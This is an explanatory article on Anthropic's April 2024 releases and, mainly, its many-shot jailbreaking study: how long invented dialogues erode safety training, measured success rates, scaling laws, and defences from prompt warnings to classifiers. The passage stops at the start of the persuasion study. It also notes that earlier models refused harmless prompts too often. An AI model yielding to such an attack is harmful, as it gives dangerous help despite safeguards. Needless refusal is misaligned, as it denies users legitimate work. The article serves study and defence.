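# Anthropic in April 2024: the many-shot jailbreaking and persuasion studies

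## Anthropic's models and business in April 2024, and the preparation of the Team plan

In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic published two studies of risks from language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as its Claude. The first, on 2 April, described many-shot jailbreaking, a way of overriding a model's safety training with a very long prompt full of examples. The second, on 9 April, measured how far arguments from Claude models changed people's stated opinions. On 1 May the company began selling Claude Team, a subscription for groups of at least five users.

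### Anthropic and Claude 3

Former research executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it commits itself to a public purpose as well as to profit. By the spring of 2024 its backers included Google, Amazon and Salesforce, and it had closed five funding deals in a year, totalling about $7.3 billion, according to Newsio's *Amazon-backed Anthropic launches iPhone app and business tier*, a repost of a CNBC article. Its revenue was much smaller. Anthropic's later stock-market filing, summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), shows revenue growing 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, which implies a little under $400 million for the whole of 2024.

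The company's main product that spring was Claude 3, a family of three models that it announced on 4 March. Haiku was the smallest, fastest and cheapest, Sonnet was in the middle, and Opus was the largest and most capable. All three accepted images as well as text. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the model card (technical description) that Anthropic issued with the models, reports that Opus answered 50.4% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, against 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 60% to 80% for human experts in the relevant field. Haiku matched or outperformed Claude 2, the previous generation's large model, on most text-only tasks.

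Customers could use these models on the chat website, either for free or with an individual subscription called Claude Pro. Developers could also use the API, an interface for sending text to a model from their own software. Amazon and Google resold access to Claude on their cloud platforms.

### What the models do with a prompt

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is often a word or part of one. Given a prompt, Claude predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text until the answer is complete. It cannot revise an earlier part of the answer unless the user gives it another turn.

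A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only the text in this window, so earlier conversations do not affect its answers unless someone pastes them in. The window holds both the user's words and the model's replies, and the model uses both as text from which to predict what comes next. The study of 2 April depends on this, because whoever writes the prompt can also write replies that the model never gave.

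Context windows grew very quickly in the year before the study. At the start of 2023 they held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). By April 2024 some models accepted 1,000,000 or more, the length of several long novels. OpenAI's original GPT-4 took 8,000 tokens, and the latest version in March 2024 took 128,000, as The Decoder, an AI news site, noted when Claude 3 came out. Claude 3 launched with a window of 200,000 tokens, or roughly 150,000 words. All three of its models could handle more than a million, and in its launch announcement, reprinted by AIwire (2024), Anthropic raised the possibility of offering that length to selected customers. Longer windows appealed to businesses because a lawyer, for example, could put one or more whole contracts into the prompt and ask questions about them.

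After a model learns to predict text, it needs safety training to learn to refuse harmful requests. The developer either has it imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or rewards good answers and penalises bad ones (reinforcement learning). Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of the second method, guides the model with a written list of principles, some of them from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The aim is a model that avoids toxic output and won't help with illegal or unethical activities. Safety training can also make a model refuse too often. Earlier Claude models refused too many harmless prompts, and the model card lists fewer such refusals among Claude 3's improvements.

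A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Besides safety training, Anthropic used automated systems to check users' prompts against its usage policy as they arrived. When a prompt was flagged, the model received an added instruction to respond more cautiously. Severe violations got no answer, and users who repeatedly violated the policy could lose access to Claude. These checks were separate from the model, so a prompt that got past its safety training would not necessarily get past them.

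### Product releases in April

Claude 3 could not search the web or open a link. On 4 April Anthropic opened a public beta (a test release available to any developer) of tool use, a feature that let developers add such abilities themselves. The beta's documentation, *Tool use (function calling)*, explains the procedure with a question about the weather in San Francisco.

The developer first describes the tool, giving its name (here "get_weather"), a plain-English explanation of what it does and when to use it, and a formal specification of the inputs it needs, in this case a city and state. The developer sends this description to the model with the user's question. If the model outputs a request for the tool, the reply contains the tool's name and the input "San Francisco, CA" in a fixed format, with a signal that the model has stopped to wait for a result. The developer's own program, not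 the model, reads the request, looks up the weather and sends back "15 degrees" as a new message, which the model uses to answer the user. A developer who only wants information in a fixed format can take it from the request and not return a result.

The model's only information about a tool is its description. Anthropic called detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommended at least three or four sentences for each tool. It said accuracy was above 90% for all three models, even with hundreds of simple tools to choose from, but the documentation does not explain how the company measured this. When a user left out a detail, Opus was more likely to ask for it, whereas Haiku tended to guess it and to call tools irrelevant to the question.

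During the beta, developers could not receive a reply piece by piece as the model produced it, and tool use did not work through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic removed both limits on 31 May, when it made tool use generally available, according to an update to The Decoder's *Anthropic makes its Claude 3 family more versatile through tool use* (2024).

On 16 April AWS (2024), Amazon's cloud division, announced that Claude 3 Opus was available on Amazon Bedrock, its service for renting models from several AI companies. Sonnet and Haiku were already there, and VentureBeat reported that Bedrock was the first managed service to offer all three. At first Opus ran only in Amazon's Oregon region. Amazon had its own interest in the release because it was investing $4 billion in Anthropic. Google, another investor, also brought Opus to its Vertex AI platform in April, but only as a preview. Opus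 became generally available there on 31 May (Bardoliwalla, 2024, *Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and tool use are generally available*).

The table compares the three models' prices on Bedrock. The last column gives the input cost of filling a 200,000-token context window.

| Model | Price per 1,000 input tokens | Price per 1,000 output tokens | Cost of one full 200,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
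| Haiku | $0.00025 | $0.00125 | $0.05 |
| Sonnet | $0.003 | $0.015 | $0.60 |
| Opus | $0.015 | $0.075 | $3.00 |

Even with the most expensive model, a prompt as long as a novel cost only a few dollars, so price was no real obstacle to very long prompts, either for businesses or for people looking for a jailbreak.

### The Team plan

Businesses were already buying Claude in other forms when Anthropic launched Claude Team, although CNBC described the plan as the company's first enterprise offering. Salesforce, Asana, Quora, Zoom and Notion were customers, many such firms were building Claude into their own products, and the drug company Pfizer used it through Bedrock to analyse scientific data, as VentureBeat reported on launch day. Claude Team added a version of the chat assistant that an employer could buy for its staff and manage centrally.

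Everything on record about the plan's preparation comes from statements Anthropic made at the launch. Its index of news posts has no entry on the plan before the launch post, and the press reports that describe the plan's development rest on interviews for that day. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, gave the fullest account to CNBC. She said Anthropic had developed the plan over "the last few quarters", in CNBC's paraphrase, and had beta-tested it with 30 to 50 customers in technology, finance, law and health care. If that is right, work on the plan probably began in 2023, before Claude 3 was released. She did not name the test customers or say what changed because of the tests.

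Amodei said that many of those same customers had asked for a dedicated product. She told CNBC that their employees were "kind of using Claude at the office already". She described 2023 to VentureBeat as a year of experimentation, after which customers had firmer views about what they needed. She said they wanted to work with Claude directly but under their own control, and felt more comfortable putting private data into a service on those terms. This is the seller's account, with no customer's version to compare it with, but it fits the product, which added management tools and larger allowances to an assistant that people could already use.

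The Team plan cost $30 per user per month with a minimum of five seats, compared with $20 for an individual Pro subscription. Users could send more messages than on Pro, and employers could manage users and billing in one place. *Introducing the Claude Team plan and iOS app* also lists access to all three Claude 3 models, the features of Pro, and the 200,000-token context window, which Anthropic recommended for legal contracts, research papers and long conversations.

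Anthropic promised to add connections to company data, such as code repositories and customer records, and citations that would let users check the model's claims against reliable sources. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported plans for shared project folders whose documents Claude could use in its answers. Team customers would also get tool use, according to a TechCrunch report that livesciencenet reposted. Without these features, the product that went on sale on 1 May was closer to a group subscription with an administrator than to software connected to the customer's own data.

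OpenAI charged the same price for its own business plan. BusinessLIVE (2024) noted that the launch might also put Anthropic in competition with Google and Amazon for corporate spending. Both companies were investors in Anthropic and resold its models.

An iPhone app came out on the same day, free to users on every plan. It synced conversations with the website and let people photograph something and ask about it. The free allowance was small. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Claude Team plan and iOS app* that he tried the app that day and, after two prompts, got a notice that he had three left until the limit reset in five hours. Free users got Sonnet, and Opus required a paid subscription. There was no Android version yet, and Amodei told CNBC that the company had just hired its first Android engineer.

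Neither Anthropic's launch post nor the launch-day interviews connect the Team plan with the two April studies. The dates are close, but the long development that Amodei described gives no reason to think that the launch and the studies were timed to coincide.

*Anthropic joins OpenAI in going after business customers* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that Anthropic added Claude for Enterprise, a plan for large organisations, in September 2024. By late 2026 the Team plan accepted groups of two to 150 people, and Anthropic charged $25 a month for a standard seat, less than at launch.

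## How many-shot jailbreaking works and what the study found

### From examples to a jailbreak

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt reads "banana: yellow, grass: green, blood: red, sky:". It contains no instructions, but a capable model will probably continue with "blue" because that fits the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call each pair of question and answer a shot. The examples don't change the model itself, so the effect disappears when they are removed from the prompt.

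Short context windows left room for only a few examples in a prompt. As windows grew, researchers could try hundreds. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), which Google DeepMind posted about two weeks after Anthropic's study, reports significant gains on a wide variety of ordinary tasks from prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples.

Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability to overcome safety training. Anthropic explained in its post of 2 April that the attacker writes one prompt containing a long invented dialogue, in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, and ends it with the question the attacker wants answered. The model will probably still refuse after a handful of invented exchanges, but it becomes likely to answer after a very large number. The attack in its plain form required the API, because chat websites such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users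 insert an invented history.

Anthropic credits Rao and colleagues with proposing the short version of the attack in 2023 and Wei and colleagues with studying it that year. Anthropic judged that existing safety training was enough to deal with short prompts. In 2024, it studied what happens when the number of examples rises from a few to hundreds.

### The experiments

Anthropic tested the attack in three settings, mostly on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023.

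The first setting used harmful requests. An internal model that had not been trained to refuse wrote about 10,000 questions that would break AI companies' usage policies, in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. The researchers checked 200 questions from each category by hand. To count successes, they had Claude 2.0 classify each reply as a refusal or a potentially harmful answer. It was about 98% accurate on 2,000 human-labelled replies.

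For the second setting, the researchers took yes/no questions from an existing dataset that tests for malign personality traits. They focused on psychopathy but also included other traits, such as narcissism and Machiavellianism. The harmful answer to each question is the "yes" or "no" that a person with the trait would give.

The third setting measured how often the model insulted the user. It used 568 harmless questions, such as whether the assistant knew anything about Cantonese opera. The examples in the prompt showed an assistant replying with insults.

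The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful response to the requests in the first setting.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

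Anthropic said the attack had no effect at 5 shots and worked consistently at 256. That slightly overstates the results for harmful requests. At 205 shots, the longest prompts in the table, most of the violent or hateful requests still failed, as did about a quarter of the deceptive ones. But the success rates had not levelled off, even in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens, about a third of Claude 3's context window at launch. Only about 8 shots were needed to elicit insults more than half the time, and 256 shots raised the rate above 90%.

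Anthropic published these rates without error bars. In a checklist attached to the conference version, the researchers said they preferred to spend a fixed computing budget on showing the same trend in several datasets. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each was measured on 256 test prompts and has a margin of error of about six percentage points near 50%. The overall rise is much too large to be due to chance, though the small difference between 128 and 205 shots for discrimination could easily be.

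Anthropic used the personality questions to compare Claude 2.0 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. About 128 shots were enough to make every model give the harmful answers close to 100% of the time. This is good evidence that other companies' models shared the weakness, but weaker evidence that it was dangerous, because answering "yes" to a question about psychopathy is much less harmful than giving usable instructions for violence. The researchers left out Google DeepMind's models because those did not provide the probabilities needed for the comparison. They also reported no results for Claude 3.

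Changes to the prompt's format did not remove the problem, and the attack also worked in combination with other jailbreaks.

A separate part of the team repeated the work with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark for comparing jailbreaks. On 200 harmful behaviours, prompts with 128 shots succeeded against Claude 2.0 in 31% of cases, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack in HarmBench's own results for that model. The paper Anthropic released in April 2024 already included this replication. NeurIPS, an AI conference, accepted the study later that year.

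The two figures come from different classifiers. Anthropic's team used GPT-4 to classify responses as harmful, and HarmBench used its own classifier. This difference probably does not explain the gap, because HarmBench's classifier was usually the one that labeled a response harmful when the two disagreed. The replicators also co-authored the study, so their result is a check on its code and design but not independent confirmation.

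### The power law

Besides counting successes, Anthropic measured how probable a harmful answer was to the model. The measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability with the sign reversed. A probability of 100% gives a value of 0, 37% gives 1, and 0.03% gives 8. Lower values therefore mean a more effective attack. In all three settings the average value fell as shots increased, and it followed this formula:

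expected negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

- **n** is the number of shots in the prompt.
- **C** sets the starting height of the curve. With one shot, the value is C + K. This is the intercept.
- **α** (alpha) is the exponent, which sets how steeply the value falls as shots increase.
- **K** is the floor that the value approaches as the number of shots grows without limit.

"Expected" means that the value is an average over many questions and many sets of examples.

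Suppose, as an invented example, that the harmful answer is a single word and that K = 0, C = 8 and α = 0.5. The formula's value is then 8 divided by the square root of n.

| Shots (n) | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Each time the number of shots quadruples, the value halves. On logarithmic axes, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of −0.5. Because K is 0, the value can keep falling toward 0, and a long enough prompt will bring the probability as close to 100% as the attacker likes. If K were above 0, the line would level off and the probability would have a ceiling, which would be 37% for K = 1.

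The likelihood is useful when successes are too rare for counts to show a change. Claude 2.0 gave no harmful responses to violent or hateful requests at 4 shots or at 16, so someone counting only successes would conclude that the extra examples had no effect. In the invented case, the probability grows more than fiftyfold between one shot and four, yet a tester who made 20 attempts at each length would probably see no success at either. Because the likelihood shows this early increase, researchers can fit the curve to results from short prompts and forecast how long a prompt must be for the attack to work.

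When answers are long, the measure can't be read directly as a success rate, because it gives the probability of one exact answer, which even a fully compliant model is very unlikely to produce word for word. For the harmful requests, the values ran to several hundred, which corresponds to a probability of practically zero, although in many cases the model was giving harmful answers of its own. The value translates directly into a success rate only when answers are about a word long, as in the personality questions.

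The simple formula also gives an infinite value at n = 0. Anthropic therefore tried a "bounded" version that levels off at both ends. It fitted the personality results better at small numbers of shots, but the researchers acknowledged that this might be only because it has one more adjustable number.

### The case for ordinary in-context learning

Anthropic proposed that the attack is in-context learning with harmful examples. If so, it will be hard to prevent without damaging in-context learning, which users want.

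The shape of the curves is one piece of evidence that the jailbreak shares a mechanism with ordinary learning from examples in a prompt. The researchers gave a model increasing numbers of examples from six harmless question sets, which covered trivia, logic, common sense and other topics. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers fell along the same kind of curve as in the jailbreak. But they ran these tests on the base model for Claude 2.0, before its safety training, so the two sets of curves do not come from quite the same model. Similar curves can also have different causes, so the resemblance makes a shared mechanism plausible but does not establish one.

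The other main piece of evidence comes from model size. Anthropic attacked five models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger ones tended to need fewer examples. The larger models had higher exponents, so adding shots had more effect. Larger models are also better in-context learners on many ordinary tasks, so a shared mechanism would account for the result. The finding is uncomfortable because the most capable models could do the most harm.

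An appendix to the same paper complicates this argument. The researchers tested an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and fitted curves to two harmless datasets, school mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. A single exponent fit every model size. Larger models did better by a fixed amount at any number of shots, but they did not learn faster from the examples. The psychopathy questions did not fit this pattern. The effect of size on in-context learning therefore varies by task, and the higher exponents in the Claude 2.0 family are weaker evidence than they first appear.

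The researchers also proposed an explanation for how a power law might arise inside a model. It builds on induction heads, small components that continue repeated sequences. If "b" followed the token "a" earlier in the prompt, then when "a" appears again, an induction head finds that earlier "b" and makes "b" more likely to come next.

In the simplified model, one such component takes a signal from each example, averages the signals and passes the average to the final question. Each signal combines a part shared by all the examples, such as "name the colour", with a part specific to that example. With more examples, the specific parts tend to cancel out. After n examples, the average typically differs from the shared part by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and the probability of a successful attack approaches its limit as this difference shrinks.

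In the April version, Anthropic derived an exponent of 1/2 for varied examples and 1 for exact repetitions. In the conference version, a more careful calculation gives an exponent of 1 for varied examples too. Differences in opposite directions cancel out on average, leaving a term that depends on the square of the difference, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The calculation shows that simple averaging is enough to produce a power law. Anthropic left testing whether Claude averages in this way for future work, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. The predicted exponent changed from 1/2 to 1 without any new measurements, which suggests that the account was never closely tied to the measured slopes. A fixed exponent also cannot explain why the slopes in the Claude 2.0 family grew steeper with model size.

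### Later tests of the explanation

Other curves fit about as well as the power law. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived one from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. They treat the model as if it were updating the probabilities of different hypotheses about the text it is given. In the simplest version of a jailbreak, the two hypotheses are that the assistant in the text refuses harmful requests and that it complies with them. Safety training makes the second improbable at first, and each example of compliance raises its odds.

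Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 against compliance and each example multiplies them by 1.1. After 50 examples the probability of compliance is about 11%. It reaches 50% after about 72 examples and 93% after 100. Although the odds grow at a steady rate, most of the rise in probability comes between 50 and 100 examples.

Arora and colleagues tested this law against the power law and two other curves. They first trained small models on artificial data, fitted each law to the first 5% of the results and used it to predict the rest. The Bayesian law did best, with an average error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. They then fitted the laws to seven Gemma and Llama models from Google and Meta, using ordinary tasks as well as jailbreaks. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences among the four laws were not statistically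 significant. Anthropic's data fit a power law, but they do not show that the power law is the true form. Arora and colleagues also did not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

The results do support the broader idea that the attack is a form of in-context learning. The researchers compared a Llama model before and after it was trained to follow instructions. The trained version started with a lower probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back.

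*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian approach. It predicts that a model's behaviour will change suddenly, along an S-shaped curve, as examples are added to the prompt, and its fitted equations forecast where the change will occur. A developer who tested only moderately long prompts could easily miss a change that appears in slightly longer ones.

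*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the evidence that fits Anthropic's explanation least well. Success against Llama and Qwen models depended more on the length of the prompt than on the content of the examples, and did not rise steadily as examples were added. If in-context learning were the whole explanation, content should matter a great deal. Anthropic's main experiments cannot separate the effect of more examples from the effect of a longer prompt, because the two always increased together. In its other tests on Claude 2.0, however, the subject matter of the examples did make a difference.

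The two studies are hard to compare directly because Kim and colleagues used different models, counted successes instead of measuring likelihood, and added a malicious instruction to the prompts in their main tests. Without that instruction, the models mostly resisted. In-context learning remains the best explanation for the results on Claude 2.0, but in some other models long prompts may also weaken safety training, largely regardless of what the examples teach.

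## Defences against many-shot jailbreaking and the decision to publish

A short enough context window would stop many-shot jailbreaking completely, because the examples would not fit. Anthropic called this the simplest solution but did not want to take long inputs away from users who benefited from them. It tested two other approaches, training the model further and changing the prompt before it reaches the model.

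### Training the model to resist

Anthropic judged training by its effect on the power law's intercept (set by C) and exponent (α). The table uses the earlier invented case (C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0) to show how many shots an attacker would need for a 37% or 61% probability of the harmful answer if training changed C or α.

| Effect of training | C | α | Shots for 37% | Shots for 61% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
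| None | 8 | 0.5 | 64 | 256 |
| Intercept doubled | 16 | 0.5 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Exponent halved | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 | 65,536 |

Doubling C quadruples the number of shots an attacker needs to reach any given probability. Halving α squares that number, and if α were 0, extra examples would have no effect. Raising the floor, K, would also help by capping the probability an attacker could reach. In Anthropic's longest prompts of harmful requests, each example took about 340 tokens. At that length, 256 shots fill less than half of Claude 3's original context window, while 4,096 shots need about 1.4 million tokens.

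Anthropic first measured the curve at several stages of ordinary safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The intercept rose as training went on, but the exponent did not fall, and K did not change significantly. (One figure caption in the paper has the intercept falling. That is a slip, since a lower intercept would make harmful answers more probable.)

The researchers then trained models on the attack itself. In the supervised version, they trained a model on harmless replies to attack prompts of up to 10 shots and tested it on prompts of up to 30. In the reinforcement learning version, a smaller Claude 2.0 model wrote its own replies to such prompts, and a separate scoring model penalised the harmful ones. Both methods raised the intercept and left the exponent nearly unchanged. In its blog post, Anthropic said that this kind of training "merely delayed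 the jailbreak".

The probable reason is that refusal training changes what the model does by default but not how it learns from a prompt. In Bayesian terms, it lowers the starting odds of compliance but not how much each example multiplies them. One of Anthropic's side results fits this reading. After enough supervised training, harmless examples in the prompt no longer made a harmless reply more likely, presumably because the model had already learned to give one, but harmful examples still had about as much effect as before.

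Increasing the number of examples an attack needs can protect a model with a short context window, if the attack then needs more examples than the window holds. But context windows were growing, and the researchers had found that adding a second jailbreak to the prompt could bring the number back down. They left open whether a different kind of training would do better.

### Changing the prompt

Anthropic tried two additions to the prompt. The first was 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal from Claude 2.0, placed before the user's text. The second was a paragraph before the user's text, warning the model that the question might be a trick and telling it that it was free to refuse, with a one-line reminder at the end of the prompt.

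In Anthropic's tests of deception requests at 205 shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with no defence, 54% with the refusal examples and 2% with the warning. The attack's examples outnumbered the refusals ten to one, and Anthropic thought it impractical to add more refusals as attacks grew longer. With 256 test questions, chance alone could explain the drop from 61% to 54%, although the refusals lowered the success rate slightly at every length tested. The warning's effect is far too large to be chance, and it also held at shorter lengths.

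The paper leaves some doubt about which requests these figures describe. Its main text presents them as results for deception, but its appendix describes a test on questions from all four categories of harmful request. The undefended rate of 61% is close to the 59% average of the four rates in the main experiment and well below the 73% for deception alone, so the figures may cover all four categories. That would not change the comparison between the defences.

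The blog post gives the same fall, from 61% to 2%, for an unnamed technique. Anthropic describes the technique as one of several methods that involve "classification and modification of the prompt". The numbers match, so the technique was almost certainly the warning, which modifies the prompt but doesn't classify it. A company could use a classifier to find suspicious prompts and add the warning only to those, but the published 2% comes from adding it to every prompt in the test.

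A warning on every prompt might make the model refuse harmless requests, a fault that Anthropic had just worked to reduce in Claude 3. The researchers did not measure how the warning affected the model's usefulness for ordinary tasks and left that to future work. Anthropic said it had put some mitigations in place on its own systems but did not say which ones.

### The decision to publish

Anthropic published the attack although training had failed to stop it and the side effects of the one defence that worked well were unknown. It gave four reasons. It wanted other researchers to help find a fix quickly. It had already shared the details in confidence with academics and competing companies, and hoped to encourage a habit of sharing such findings openly. The attack was so simple that others would probably discover it soon, if they had not already. Anthropic also did not think that current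 models posed "truly catastrophic risks", but future ones might, so it thought it better to work on jailbreaks early.

Before publishing the paper, Anthropic held a meeting with many other language model developers and presented the attack and its own results on defences. It did not name the companies or say how much time they had to prepare.

Anthropic acknowledged in the paper that malicious users could easily adopt the method, which was the main objection to publishing it. It judged that the benefits of disclosure outweighed this risk for the time being, partly because few organisations yet used language models in areas such as defence, health care or infrastructure.

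*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, withheld the prompts that had worked but offered the full material to researchers on request, arguing that exact wording could help attackers more than it helped research. This general argument applies only partly to many-shot jailbreaking, which needs no secret wording. Anyone who understands the idea can reproduce it, so Anthropic could not have explained the problem publicly without also revealing the attack.

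The timing is harder to defend. A company can add a warning or a filter to a model it runs itself, but not to copies that people have already downloaded, and two of the models in the study, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, were available to download. The added harm was probably small even for those models, because fine-tuning can also override their safety training. Anthropic's third reason is the strongest. Waiting a few months would probably not have kept the method secret, because the short version of the attack was already public and Google DeepMind released its own work on many-shot prompts within weeks of Anthropic's study.

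### Reception

Some developers thought there was little to disclose. In *Jailbreaking research out of Anthropic*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user called the result "kind of obvious" and recalled breaking a custom chatbot by filling its context with example conversation. Another compared it with the early days of chat models, when a suggestive dialogue could make almost any model say horrible things. These comments support Anthropic's view that others would find the attack, but they leave out what the study added. It measured how the attack's success grows with length and gave evidence that standard training does not stop it. The second user also doubted that a general-purpose model could ever resist every such attack, and suggested a separate moderation system.

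SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researchers detail how 'many-shot jailbreaking' can manipulate AI responses* (2024) raised a different objection, asking why it mattered if someone tricked a model into explaining how to pick a lock when the information was easy to find elsewhere. It also accused Anthropic of caring more about censorship than about the quality of the model's answers. The point about availability is fair for lock-picking, which Anthropic used as an illustration, but much weaker for weapons instructions. It is also an objection to safety training in general.

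Several reports went beyond the evidence or left out part of it:

- **Novelty.** SiliconANGLE called the attack a discovery and did not mention the short-prompt studies. Anthropic had credited them in the paper and described the long version only as "newly feasible".
- **Models.** Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier* has a Claude 3 model in its headline, although the article correctly states that the tests used Claude 2. It also reported that the attack worked on Google's Gemini. An AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, OECD's *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024), likewise lists Google DeepMind's models as affected. Anthropic did not test any Google model. The mistake may come from the paper's abstract, which mentions Google DeepMind as a provider of long context windows.
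- **Defences.** SiliconANGLE counted fine-tuning among the methods that had shown promise in significantly reducing the attack's success. The Decoder's *Anthropic study reveals how malicious examples can bypass LLM safety measures* repeated the fall from 61% to 2% as the work of a technique that classifies and modifies prompts. That follows the blog post, but the paper shows that a plain warning was enough.

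### Defences in 2025 and 2026

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a better result from training. They combined two defences on a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Panickssery also co-wrote Anthropic's study.

The first defence, input sanitisation, removes the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. An attacker can then no longer pass off invented replies as the model's own and has to make up substitute markers. The second defence is fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply, and half of these used substitute markers. The rest were normal conversations and a few number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

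The table shows the share of replies that one of the two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found inappropriate. The prompts had 48 shots, except in the third harmful set, which had 28.

| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
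| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Fine-tuning also flattened the curve, which Anthropic's training had not done. In three of the four sets, extra examples no longer made the bad reply more likely. A slight slope remained in the first harmful set, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would start to succeed at around 256 shots.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anthropic's result to the substitute markers in their training data, without which the training did not carry over to new kinds of attack. Length may also explain part of the difference, since Anthropic trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as those they tested. Their prompts never exceeded 8,192 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept. They also suspect that sanitisation worked so well partly because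 a small model could not interpret unfamiliar markers. Anthropic had found that changed markers seemed, if anything, to help the attacker on Claude 2.0.

Unlike Anthropic, the researchers measured the loss of usefulness, and found it small. The fine-tuned model learned a new task from examples as well as the original did, and it refused fewer harmless requests. In long, ordinary conversations, however, both judges preferred the original model's replies, by 53% to about 20%.

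Meta reported that fine-tuning had improved Llama 3.1's resistance to the attack. Kim and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned models they tested resisted long runs of harmful examples better than a base model did, but were more vulnerable than it after long runs of harmless ones. Training against the pattern of the attack may therefore not remove the effect of prompt length.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) presents SafeEnd, a prompt-based defence that substantially reduced the success of these attacks on both open models and models reached through an API, with little loss of usefulness and little extra computing. The paper reports that harmful examples gradually shift the model's internal representation of the final question away from the region associated with refusal. If a single demonstration can counteract this shift, the weak result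 from Anthropic's 20 refusals was probably not due to their number alone.

Anthropic put more effort into separate filters, much as the forum user had suggested. Its Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, are models that check prompts and replies against written rules about what is allowed. A filter on replies can block a harmful answer even after a long prompt has overcome the main model's safety training. Of the 10,000 jailbreak prompts Anthropic generated for the test in *Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% succeeded against an unprotected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added. The system needed 23.7% more computing power and caused the model to refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

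The version Anthropic described in January 2026 needs much less extra computation. A simple probe reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which looks at the prompt and the reply together. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system adds about 1% to the computation required, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it in 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, which is a single strategy that works for many different requests.

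These tests pooled many kinds of jailbreak, so they do not give a separate success rate for many-shot attacks. Anthropic's main concern was help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a much narrower range of harm than in the 2024 study, which included insults and discrimination. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the new system, also cautioned that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually find ways around defences that once worked.

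## The persuasion study: design, results and later evidence

On 9 April, a week after the jailbreaking paper, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. A model can persuade people without being jailbroken, and one that argues well can help a disinformation campaign as well as a health campaign. Earlier experiments had found GPT-3 about as persuasive as human writers on a handful of contested issues. Anthropic wanted to know whether models become more persuasive as they improve.

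### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have firm views, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. For each topic they prepared a supporting and an opposing claim, 56 claims in all.

For every claim, three participants each wrote a supporting argument of about 250 words. They could write in any style, and the most persuasive author would earn a bonus. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length for the same claims. Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku were compact models, while Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus were larger "frontier" models.

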